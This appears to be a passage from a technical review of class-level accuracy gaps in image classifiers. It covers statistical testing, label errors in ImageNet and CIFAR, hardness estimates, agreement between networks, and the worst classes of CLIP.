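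Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain MR²'s results, because it would help any method compared with the baseline. The 13 rival methods in the same comparison changed accuracy on the hard third by between −1.2 and +0.9 points, and they did not consistently lose accuracy on the easy third. All the networks started from the same pretrained model, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. The classes may also have been sorted separately for each network, using that network's own accuracies. This would prevent regression from favouring MR², but the "hard third" would then contain different classes for different methods.

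### Splitting, repeating and pairing

The most direct remedy is to rank the classes by their accuracy on one half of the test images and measure the gap on the other half. The auditor can then swap the halves and average the two results, so that every image counts toward the estimate. This removes the false gap because chance errors in the first half don't carry over to the second. However, the ranking is noisier because it uses only half the images. With 25 ImageNet images per class for ranking, some classes end up in the wrong third, and ResNet-50's estimated gap would be about 28 points instead of the true 31.5. For worst-class accuracy, the auditor can similarly find the worst class on one half and report its accuracy on the other with a Wilson interval.

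A ranking can also come from outside the test set. Pukowski and Osmani, for example, use one based on training, which luck in the test images cannot affect. A third network can also supply the ranking, even on the same test images, provided it shares errors equally with the two networks being compared.

Repeated training deals with a different source of noise, the variation between training runs. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compares five networks trained on randomly cropped ImageNet pictures with five trained without cropping, giving 25 pairs. In an average pair, 123 classes (12.3%) did worse with cropping, but only 17 classes did worse in more than 70% of the pairs. Someone who trained only one network of each kind would therefore have blamed cropping for many losses that would not recur in a second attempt.

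Repeated runs cannot correct for an unlucky choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. Zhu and colleagues ran each experiment three times and report standard deviations between runs of about 0.1 to 0.4 points for overall accuracy and for the averages of the thirds. The choice of test images adds a standard error of roughly 0.4 points to the average of a hard third, which is based on about 16,700 images. A gain of 3.2 points is much larger than either.

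A comparison between two networks is more precise when it uses their answers on each image, not only their totals. Suppose an old network recognises 8 of 50 images of screens and a new one recognises 14. If the new network gets the same 8 right plus 6 more, all six images on which they differ favour the new one, and the chance of a result this one-sided between equally good networks is 3%. If they share only 2 correct answers, 12 images favour the new network and 6 favour the old one, and the chance of a split at least that uneven is 24%. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. It requires the predictions for individual images, so researchers should publish them along with the accuracies.

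Pukowski and Osmani trained 16 networks on the original data and 16 on resampled data, paired them by random seed, and tested whether the average change in each gap measure differed from zero. When they added real held-out images of the hard classes in CIFAR-100, the change in the maximum gap was 4.7 to 11.4 times its standard error, and the change in the easy-minus-hard gap was 13.9 to 26.0 times its standard error. The maximum gap changed more in absolute terms but varied more between runs, so a measure that averages many classes is better at detecting a modest improvement. The 16 pairs share four resampled or pruned datasets, so they are not fully independent, but with ratios this large, the changes are very unlikely to be due to chance.

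### Testing 1,000 classes at once

An auditor who tests every class separately at the 95% confidence level will wrongly find a difference in about 5% of the classes where none exists. If none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes truly differed, that would mean about 50 false alarms.

The best-known test of this kind comes from Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*. They trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each strength of random cropping. For each class, the null hypothesis is that cropping raises mean accuracy. A one-sided Welch test, which does not assume equal variances, compares the runs without cropping to the runs with it:

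$$t=\frac{\bar a_{\text{without}}-\bar a_{\text{with}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s^2_{\text{without}}}{N_{\text{without}}}+\dfrac{s^2_{\text{with}}}{N_{\text{with}}}}}$$

Here *ā* is the mean accuracy on the class, *s*² is the variance of that accuracy between runs, and *N* is the number of runs. The preprint has a minus sign under the root, presumably a typo, since a difference of variances can be negative. A large positive *t* is evidence that cropping did not help the class.

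In the conference version, Balestriero and colleagues reject the hypothesis for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence and 2.6% at 99%, compared with 4.4% and 2.1% in the preprint. The last column below gives the number of rejections expected if cropping had no effect on any class.

| Confidence level | Classes rejected | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59 | 100 |
| 95% | 45 | 50 |
| 99% | 26 | 10 |

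Chance alone could produce the 45 rejections at the 95% level, so that result by itself does not show that cropping harmed any class. The 99% result is stronger evidence, with 16 more rejections than expected by chance. The pattern across the three levels also looks unlike pure noise, because only 33 classes fall between the 90% and 99% thresholds, where chance would put 90, while the most extreme results are more common than expected. We would expect this pattern if cropping helped most classes and clearly hurt a few.

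The chance column is also a worst case, because a class that cropping really helps will rarely trigger a false alarm. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, the same test rejected the hypothesis for only one class (0.1%) at 95% confidence. Many of the 45 rejections for ResNet-50 are therefore probably real, but an auditor cannot tell from the rates which ones. To name individual classes, the auditor could apply the Bonferroni correction and name only those with p-values below 0.00005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the classes named. To keep that share to 5%, the auditor would sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.00005, and name every class up to that point.

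Even a correct rejection of the null hypothesis applies only to accuracy on the test images used, because the test measures variance between training runs while the 50 test images per class stay fixed. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, the class "palace" did worse with cropping in all 25 comparisons, with an average loss of 4.4 points, or about two images. The loss was consistent between runs, but another 50 palace images might not show it.

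The rejection rate also does not measure the class gap. Balestriero and colleagues point out that cropping could widen the gap without harming any class, by helping some classes much more than others.

Choosing the best of many results for each class tends to overstate accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50's overall accuracy would rise from 77.14% to 79.37% if each class could use the cropping strength that suited it best. They choose those strengths on the same images they use for scoring, so some of the 2.2-point gain is luck. Choosing each class's strength on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the gain is luck.

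## Checking whether the labels are at fault

More test images and more training runs reduce random error, but they do not correct for wrong labels. If a test image is mislabelled, a network that classifies it correctly is marked wrong in every run. Some classes have far more wrong or ambiguous labels than others, so measured accuracy can differ between classes that the network recognises equally well. An auditor who finds a class with low accuracy should look at its images before attributing the errors to the network.

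### How a correct answer becomes an error

Some ImageNet classes are near-synonyms, such as "monitor" and "screen" or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database of English words that defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires with sunlight. Kisel and colleagues point out that the dataset's makers did not keep to this meaning, so both classes contain sunglasses.

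When two class names are near-synonyms, a model's slight bias toward one of them is enough to produce a large gap in accuracy between the classes. On ImageNet's training images, Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP predicted "laptop" for 35.8% of the images labelled "laptop" and "notebook" for 65.8% of those labelled "notebook", a gap of 30 points. If either word counts as correct for both classes, the accuracies are 80.4% and 83.0%, and the gap is 2.6 points.

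Other images show several objects but have only one label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 75% of the images with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label on only 29.9% of the "desktop computer" images. The best networks reached 71.1%, so they must have learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. A single object can also belong to two classes, as with the velvet bags and clothes in "velvet", one of the hard classes in Cui and colleagues' study.

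ImageNet contains plainly wrong labels partly because the workers who confirmed its labels saw no alternatives. Beyer and colleagues found a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Workers would probably have noticed these mistakes if they had also seen the correct labels.

Fine-grained animal classes have some of the worst labels. An expert who checked four classes of the weasel family for Kisel and colleagues found that the labels were correct for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of the "weasel" images, 32% of the "polecat" images and 2% of the "black-footed ferret" images (one of the 50 in the validation set). Of those 50 images, 80% show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own.

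Wrong labels can also make a network look better than it is. Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50 matched the labels of 8 images in its worst class, so it must have matched at least 8 in "black-footed ferret". At least 7 of those images showed some other animal. The training set has the same labelling mistakes, and the network had learned them.

### How the ReaL labels were made

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set and called the result ReaL, for "reassessed labels". To find candidate labels, they collected the predictions of 19 models and added the original label. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images as a reference. Beyer and colleagues then searched for the best combination of models and chose six whose proposals included 97.1% of the experts' labels. Using six models instead of 19 reduced the average number of candidates per image from 13 to 7.4.

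Beyer and colleagues kept the original label without further checks if all the models agreed with it. That left 24,889 images for human raters. Five raters looked at each image with up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each label. Beyer and colleagues then combined the answers using a statistical method that estimated and accounted for each rater's error rate. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth rater because it indirectly drew on expert websites.

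The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images had no acceptable label, and Beyer and colleagues dropped them.

An answer is correct under ReaL if it matches any of the image's labels. For a single class, Kirichenko and colleagues write this as

$$a_k^{\text{ReaL}}=\frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x\in X_k}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x)\in L(x)\right]$$

where *X*ₖ is the set of images whose original label is *k*, *f*(*x*) is the network's answer and *L*(*x*) is the set of ReaL labels. The original label still decides which class an image counts towards. If an image labelled "screen" has the ReaL labels "screen", "monitor" and "desk", the answer "desk" raises the accuracy of "screen".

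### Label co-occurrence

Label co-occurrence measures how often two classes apply to the same image. Kirichenko and colleagues define it as

$$C_{kl}=\frac{\text{number of images with both labels }k\text{ and }l}{\text{number of images with label }k}$$

The overlap between labels is 87% for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", so most images with the first label also have the second. It is 64% for "seashore" and "sandbar" but only 9% for "frying pan" and "wok".

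The co-occurrence rate of two classes depends on which class it is calculated from. Suppose 100 images show a keyboard, 40 of them also show a space bar, and no other image shows a space bar. The co-occurrence rate is then 100% as a share of the space bar images and 40% as a share of the keyboard images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compare the meanings of classes, because two classes with high co-occurrence may mean the same thing or only appear together. Sunglass and sunglasses are similar in meaning, whereas an academic gown and a mortarboard are different objects that people wear together. A frying pan and a wok are similar but rarely appear in the same image, so a network that confuses them is usually making a real mistake.

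### Is the gap only bad labels?

Bad labels seem to explain only part of the class gap. When Cui and colleagues scored with ReaL labels, accuracy on the worst ImageNet class rose from 16% to 45%, while the best class stayed at 100%. The maximum gap shrank by about a third, from 84 to 55 points. Cui and colleagues do not name the class at 45%, so it may not be "screen".

Chance cannot explain the remaining gap. Beyer and colleagues report an overall ReaL accuracy of 82.9% for a ResNet-50. If the network's true accuracy were 82.9% on every class, random variation would lower the worst class only to about 64%, well above the observed 45%.

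The errors ReaL corrects therefore account for a large part of the gap but not all of it. ReaL has errors of its own, so the test does not show how much of the remaining 55 points is a true difference in accuracy between classes. About half of the images kept their original label because the models' predictions matched it, so mistakes that all the models had learned could remain. For fine-grained animals, Beyer and colleagues judged ReaL to be no better than the original labels.

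A newer relabelling suggests that ReaL still marks many correct answers as wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. On 3,583 images whose single ReaL label differs from the original label, EVA-02, a strong vision transformer, was right 30% of the time according to ReaL but 71% according to ReImageNet. Some of this increase comes from ReImageNet accepting more labels per image.

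ReaL can also be too lenient. A network that answers "desk" for an image of a screen on a desk gets credit even if it cannot recognise screens. The true accuracy of the worst class could therefore be higher or lower than 45%.

### Later audits of ImageNet and CIFAR

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used a model's predictions to flag suspicious test labels and showed each flagged image to five online workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. The error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged images.

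Two later audits did not rely on flagging. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) examined ImageNet's 269 wildlife classes. For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who studied groups of related classes, wrote definitions based on the actual images and drew a box around each object.

| Audit | Labels checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | CIFAR-10 test set | at least 0.54% |
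| Northcutt and colleagues | CIFAR-100 test set | at least 5.85% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | at least 5.83% |
| Luccioni and Rolnick | ImageNet wildlife classes | 12.3% |
| Volkov and colleagues | ImageNet validation set | about 12% |

The 12% in ReImageNet includes the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues also found that 33.3% of images need more than one label, compared with 14.9% in ReaL. The difference is partly due to definition, because they asked for every object that stands out at first glance. Their annotators were not wildlife experts, so the animal labels are less certain.

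Label error rates vary greatly between classes. Luccioni and Rolnick found that 7% of bird images and 27% of reptile images had wrong labels. In 16 wildlife classes, at least half of the images were mislabeled, and in five classes more than 90% were.

The audits also disagree with each other. Kisel and colleagues compared earlier audits and found that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed in more than one. All the reviewers agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation set, or about six in ten of the images with more than one review.

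CIFAR-10 provides the best evidence that wrong labels don't fully explain low worst-class accuracy, because its labels are much cleaner. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed only 54 wrong labels among its 10,000 test images. The 56-layer ResNet tested by Benz and colleagues missed 163 of the 1,000 cats. Even if all 54 wrong labels were on images labelled "cat", they would account for at most a third of those misses.

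### Relabelling the worst classes

An auditor can start by listing the most common wrong predictions for each of the worst classes. The confusion rate from class *k* to class *l* is the share of *k*'s test images that the network labels *l*. Calculating it in both directions is useful because a network that predicts one of two synonymous labels more often than the other will make most of its errors in one direction.

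The next step is to have people relabel a sample of images from these classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) relabelled ten validation images per class, which is enough to estimate an average over 1,000 classes but too few to judge a single class. If five of ten labels are wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for the class's label error rate runs from 24% to 76%. The 20 worst ImageNet classes have only 1,000 validation images in total, so it is practical to check them all.

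For larger test sets, auditors may need to check a sample of the labels rather than all of them. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a method that groups images by class and by how closely earlier annotators agreed, then updates the margin of error as auditors check more labels. The margin remains valid however often they look at it, so they can stop checking once the margin is small enough.

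The sample should include images that the network classified correctly. Wrong labels are much more common among images that a model misclassifies, so a sample of only those images would overstate the share of wrong labels in the class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that models tend to misclassify.

Relabellers need training, written definitions and a set of candidate labels to choose from. They should not know which label is the original and which is the network's. Untrained workers can make the labels worse. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), one online worker's label for each CIFAR-100 training image differed from the original about 40% of the time. The auditor may need an expert to label animals.

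A second model can help find mistakes in the labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, showed trained annotators difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their labels. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted the model's label or added it to their own. They rejected it in the rest, so the model was useful for choosing which labels to recheck but could not replace the annotators.

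The auditor then rescores the network with the new labels and reports the new accuracy next to the original. The result can depend on how the auditor treats images with no valid label. Suppose 5 of a class's 50 images have no valid label and the network is right on 27 of the other 45. Its accuracy on the class is 60% if the five images are left out, as in ReImageNet, and 64% if they count as correct, as in the study with GPT-4o.

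### Merge, accept several labels or keep the gap

The right decision depends on what the relabelling shows.

| Finding | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes contain the same kind of object | "laptop" and "notebook" | Merge the classes or accept either answer |
| Images often show objects from both classes | "seashore" and "sandbar" | Accept several labels |
| People can tell the classes apart and the labels are right | "frying pan" and "wok" | Keep the gap as real |
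| Hardly any images show the named class | "black-footed ferret" | Leave the class out until new images are available |

Merging two classes makes sense when the classifier's users do not need to tell them apart. But a merged class for laptops and notebooks would have 2,600 training images, twice as many as a normal class, so the data would no longer be balanced. Accepting either label as correct keeps the original classes and lets the auditor rescore old networks without retraining them.

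It is not always clear whether two labels are synonyms, even with "monitor" and "screen". Volkov and colleagues gave both labels to an image of an old cathode-ray computer monitor but note that not every cathode-ray screen is a monitor. An auditor who does not treat the two as synonyms would accept "monitor" only for images that show a monitor.

Accepting several labels can hide real mistakes. Kirichenko and colleagues warn that a network may answer "academic gown" even when an image shows only a mortarboard. Volkov and colleagues used a stricter test, cropping images so that each contained one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on the crops, although some of the drop may come from losing useful context.

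Relabelling can also change conclusions about training methods, including how much harm data augmentation appears to do to individual classes.

### Errors in the training labels

Correcting the test labels gives a better measure of the network's accuracy but does not undo what the network learned from wrong training labels. If many of the training images labelled "tiger cat" show tigers, the network may be bad at recognising tiger cats even under perfect test labels, so wrong training labels can cause a real gap in accuracy between classes.

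Checking every training image by hand is rarely practical. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that flags an image if the pattern of weight changes it would produce in training fits another class better than its labelled one. On average, at least 93% of the flagged labels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101 were wrong. But on a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by online workers, the method found only 28% of the errors between classes in the same superclass, compared with 54% of the others. For similar classes such as maple and oak, a lack of flagged images is therefore only weak evidence that the labels are right, and people still need to check those images.

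Automatic cleaning may also affect some classes more than others. Beyer and colleagues removed about 10% of ImageNet's training images because their labels didn't match the predictions of a strong network trained without them. This raised the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained for 270 epochs from 76.9% to 77.8%. But such a filter removes the most images from classes that the strong network often misclassifies, so an auditor should check how many images each class has left.

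## Sorting classes into easy and hard

A list of 1,000 class accuracies is hard to reason about, so researchers usually sort the classes into a few groups by difficulty. They can measure difficulty by test accuracy or by a network's behaviour during training. Both measures depend on the model used, so an auditor also needs to know whether the classes that are hard for one model are hard for others.

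### Thirds by a reference model

Cui and colleagues adapted their thirds from the groups used in research on long-tailed data, but ranked the classes by a reference model's accuracy rather than by number of images. The reference model was ResNet-50 for ImageNet and WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-100. They ranked the classes separately for the two CLIP models, using the smaller model's accuracy. The table gives each group's mean accuracy in per cent.

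| Test set and model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, CLIP (ResNet-50) | 84.3 | 61.8 | 33.4 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet, CLIP (ResNet-101) | 83.6 | 63.1 | 40.3 | 62.3 |

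The hard third of ImageNet classes accounts for 61% of ResNet-50's errors and the easy third for only 10%. ViT-B made 33% fewer errors than ResNet-50 on the easy classes, 29% fewer on the medium ones and 23% fewer on the hard ones. Its accuracy still rose more on the hard classes, by 9.5 points compared with 2.3 on the easy ones, because ResNet-50 had made far more errors on the hard classes.

The cuts are arbitrary, and a class just below a cut may be no harder than the one just above it. The CLIP rows also use a different class ranking from the other ImageNet rows, so the 33.4% for CLIP and the 59.4% for ResNet-50 are averages over different sets of "hard" classes.

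The method becomes circular when the same model supplies both the ranking and the errors to be explained. If "hard" means that ResNet-50 has low accuracy on a class, then calling "screen" hard cannot explain why ResNet-50 has low accuracy on it. In an extreme case, *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) built a test set from images that one version of CLIP mislabels, so that version's score of 1.86% follows from how the images were chosen. A similar CLIP model that takes larger input images scores 2.02%, which is slightly more informative, but the two models probably share most of their errors.

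An auditor can reduce the circularity by ranking the classes with one network and studying the errors of another. Explanations that use a network's features, such as how widely the features of a class spread, can also be circular if the ranking comes from the same network.

### Hardness estimates from training

Pukowski and Osmani describe several hardness estimates that need no test images. Each starts with a score for a single training image. The simplest score is confidence, the probability *p* that the network gives to the correct class *y*, with low confidence indicating a hard image.

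The margin also takes the strongest competitor into account. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$M = z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k$$

The margin is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.

Pukowski and Osmani illustrate the difference between confidence and margin with a CIFAR-10 image of a frog. A trained ResNet-18 gave "frog" a probability of 0.4974, "deer" 0.4875 and every other class 0.0031 or less. A confidence of about 0.5 suggests an image of medium difficulty. But the margin, which they calculate here from probabilities instead of scores, is only 0.4974 − 0.4875 = 0.0099, so the network came very close to answering "deer". Calculated from scores, the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, about 0.02. If the nine wrong classes had shared the remaining probability equally, at about 0.056 each,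 the confidence would have been the same but the margin would have been 0.44.

A network usually classifies nearly all CIFAR training images correctly by the end of training, so the final margin says little about how long an image took to learn. The area under the margin is the average of the margins after each of the *T* epochs, or passes through the training data:

$$\text{AUM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M^{(t)}$$

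Suppose one image has margins of −2, −1, 1, 3 and 4 over five epochs and another has 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4. Both end at 4, but their averages are 1 and 4, so the first image counts as harder.

A forgetting event occurs when the network classifies an image correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. An image with the record right, wrong, right, right, wrong has two such events. The more often the network forgets an image, the harder the image is. An image that the network never classifies correctly has no forgetting events, so it would count as easy without a correction.

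To score a class, Pukowski and Osmani average the scores *h* of its *n*ₖ training images:

$$H_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h_i$$

They chose the area under the margin because an earlier benchmark of hardness estimates had found it among the most accurate and stable. They averaged it over ten networks, the number at which the estimates stabilized, and then inverted the scale so that high values meant hard classes.

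The average can hide differences within a class. A class whose four images have areas under the margin of 8, 8, 0 and 0 has the same mean as a class whose four images have 4 each, although the network barely learned two of the images in the first class. Wrong labels also make a class look harder. A picture of a tiger labelled "tiger cat" tends to have a low margin because the network gives "tiger" a higher score.

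Training-based estimates still depend on a model. Some researchers try to measure difficulty from the images alone, for example by estimating the number of independent directions in which the images of a class vary. Pukowski and Osmani note that such methods need more computation and work poorly on raw pixels, which have too many dimensions. Model-based estimates therefore remain the usual choice.

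### Hard images and hard classes

Averaging image scores is useful only if classes with many hard images also have high error rates. Pukowski and Lu (2024) tested this in *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance*, using small networks with two hidden layers of 20 units and three simple datasets with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothing).

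They mainly count an image as hard if it is a "straggler", meaning that the network misclassifies it at the point in training when the features of its class stop drawing together and start to spread out again. They also tried low confidence and energy, a measure that combines the scores of all the classes. On MNIST, the correlation between the number of hard images in a class and its error rate was 0.95 for stragglers, 0.94 for confidence and 0.91 for energy. For stragglers, it was 0.96 on KMNIST and 0.99 on FashionMNIST.

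These correlations are high partly because the two quantities are similar. A straggler is an image that a network gets wrong partway through training, and the error rate is the share of images that a network of the same design gets wrong after training. Each correlation also uses only ten classes, and the datasets are much simpler than CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The result supports using hard images to find hard classes, but it does not explain why either is hard.

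The three criteria often picked different images. The hard sets from confidence and energy overlapped by 87%, but the straggler set overlapped by only 49% with the confidence set and 46% with the energy set. The numbers of hard images per class were more alike, since two sets of counts that correlate at 0.95 and 0.94 with the same error rates must correlate with each other at 0.78 or more. An auditor can therefore trust a ranking of classes more than a list of individual hard images.

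### What easy and hard classes look like

Cui and colleagues show "ostrich", "macaw" and "trilobite" (an extinct sea animal known from fossils) as examples of easy ImageNet classes. These usually appear in simple scenes. Their hard examples are "velvet", "water jug" and "screwdriver", which appear in more complex scenes that often resemble those of other classes. "Velvet" is a material, so its images have no common shape.

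In CIFAR-100, five ResNet-18 networks trained by Pukowski and Osmani recognised 95% of the motorcycles but only 51% of the boys. The likely reason is that boys look similar to girls, babies, men and women, and a picture 32 pixels wide may not show enough detail to separate them. Motorcycles look quite different from most of the other classes in their group, which are bicycles, buses, pickup trucks and trains.

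When a photo shows several objects, prominence also affects how hard a class is. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) lists the ten easiest and ten hardest categories for CLIP in such photos. The easiest are prominent or have little connection with other categories. The hardest are inconspicuous or usually appear with something else, and CLIP tends to name the most prominent object instead.

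Reasons for a class's difficulty are easy to find once its accuracy is known, so descriptions like these are weak evidence. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, avoided this problem by showing people pairs of ImageNet images, one that every network classified correctly and one that every network misclassified, and asking which was easier for a network. The participants chose correctly 81% of the time on average, with individual scores from 72% to 89%. People can therefore see part of what makes an image hard without knowing how the networks classified it.

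### Agreement between networks

The thirds are evidence that different networks have trouble with the same classes. If ViT-B's accuracy on a class were unrelated to ResNet-50's, ViT-B would average about 83.6% on every third of ResNet-50's ranking. Instead, its averages range from 95.4% to 68.9%. That 26.5-point spread is too large for chance, though some of the agreement comes from shared test images and label errors. Cui and colleagues also ranked the classes of five smaller datasets with ResNet-18 and found similar trends for ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Benz and colleagues reported similar class patterns across architectures in 2020.

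Meding and colleagues compared results on individual images for 13 networks they trained, which differed in design, optimiser, learning rate and other settings. Each was about 69% accurate on ImageNet. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the validation images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If the networks had made their errors independently on equally difficult images, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% and wrong on practically none.

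They measured agreement between two networks with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{a_{\text{observed}}-a_{\text{chance}}}{1-a_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here *a* is the share of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. Two networks with 69% accuracy would agree on 57% of images by chance. The typical kappa was about 0.7, which corresponds to agreement on about 87%. Changing the architecture lowered kappa only slightly more than changing a minor training setting did. Label errors accounted for only a small share of the images that every network misclassified.

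The pattern held for 11 much more varied models, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and CLIP. On 46.0% of the images, at least 10 of the 11 models were correct, and on 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong.

The main counterevidence comes from the remaining 42.5% of images, which are of intermediate difficulty. When Meding and colleagues measured kappa only on these images, it fell sharply and in many cases approached zero. Some of this drop was inevitable because they had removed the images on which the models agreed. Still, two networks can rank classes differently if most of the images in those classes are of intermediate difficulty. Rankings are likely to be most stable for the easiest and hardest classes.

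Pukowski and Osmani call hardness an inherent property of the data. They cite the consistency of hardness estimates across architectures, although their own main experiments used only ResNet-18. This consistency does not prove their claim, because most of the networks compared were trained on the same ImageNet images, and a weakness in that training set could make a class hard for all of them.

Changing the training data can make a large difference. In the supplement to their paper, Cui and colleagues compare a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on each small dataset with one pretrained on ImageNet.

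| Dataset | Worst class, from scratch (%) | Worst class, after ImageNet training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 4.7 | 50.0 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 16.0 | 56.0 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 9.0 | 39.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 31.0 | 40.0 |
| Food-101 | 55.2 | 48.4 |

The worst class may differ between the two columns, and some classes have few test images. But on Flowers102, no class stayed near 5%, so the low figure came from too little training, not from flowers that a network cannot tell apart. Food-101, the largest of the five datasets, was the only one where worst-class accuracy fell.

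### CLIP's worst classes

CLIP provides a stronger test because it did not learn from ImageNet's labels. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the web to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. It can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a screwdriver", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector.

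Shao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models*, found ten ImageNet classes on which a version of CLIP had 0% accuracy, although its overall accuracy was 64.1%. They also tested a larger version and several ways of wording the text prompts. Each row of the table has its own worst 10 and worst 100 classes.

| CLIP version | Text for each class | Worst 10 (%) | Worst 100 (%) | Overall (%) |
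|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | class name only | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | "A photo of a …" | 3.2 | 20.9 | 66.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | many templates, averaged | 1.2 | 21.3 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | class name only | 0.6 | 21.3 | 71.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | "A photo of a …" | 2.8 | 26.4 | 73.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | many templates, averaged | 3.2 | 29.6 | 75.4 |

With class names only, the larger version gained 7.5 points overall but only 0.6 points on its ten worst classes, or three more correct images out of 500. For the smaller version, averaging many templates gave higher overall accuracy than the single template but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 3.2% to 1.2%, or from 16 correct images to 6. These counts are too small to show that averaging harms the worst classes in general.

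Shao and colleagues also propose a hardness estimate for CLIP. If *S*ₖₗ is the average similarity between the images of class *k* and the text for class *l*, the class-wise matching margin is

$$\text{CMM}_k = S_{kk} - \max_{l\neq k} S_{kl}$$

A negative margin means that the images of a class are on average closer to the text of another class than to their own. Among more than 200 templates, those with higher margins for the lowest tenth of classes also tended to have higher accuracy on the worst classes. Shao and colleagues use CLIP's own predictions in place of true labels, so they can estimate the margins without labelled data. However, if CLIP never predicts a class, there are no images from which to calculate that class's margin.

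CLIP probably fails on some classes partly because few of its training captions mention them. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's accuracy is below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, such as "night snake". The study used language models to help count the captions that mention each class or a synonym in large public collections of captioned images, and found many for some classes and few for others. The link to CLIP's errors is plausible but indirect, since OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. If the link is real, much of CLIP's accuracy gap between classes comes from long-tailed training data, even though the test set is balanced.

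*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) tested ImageNet-trained networks on LAIONet, a set of images for ImageNet's classes taken from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The networks did worse on classes that describe more common objects. Rarity in captions therefore seems to make a class harder for CLIP but not for networks trained on ImageNet, which has about the same number of images in each class. This is good evidence that hardness depends on the training data as well as on the class.

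Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images, has the same problem as CLIP. When Cui and colleagues used it as a zero-shot classifier for CIFAR-100, its class accuracies ranged from 99% down to 11%, whereas the worst class of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 had 51% accuracy.

### Newer vision-language models

Overall accuracy has risen since CLIP. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, found that SigLIP 2, a 2025 model of the same type, scored 85.0% on ImageNet, compared with 77.0% for a large version of CLIP. On the 73% of validation images whose labels human reviewers agreed on, SigLIP 2 scored 92.9% and CLIP scored 87.1%.

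Volkov and colleagues also used SigLIP 2 without text, by comparing each test image with labelled training images and taking a vote among the most similar ones. The two methods had similar overall accuracy, but many classes did 30 to 50 points better with text than with image comparison, or the reverse. Both methods used the same image features, so a class can be easy or hard depending only on how the classifier turns those features into an answer. The true differences are probably smaller, because Volkov and colleagues picked the best settings for each class on the same 50 images they used for scoring.

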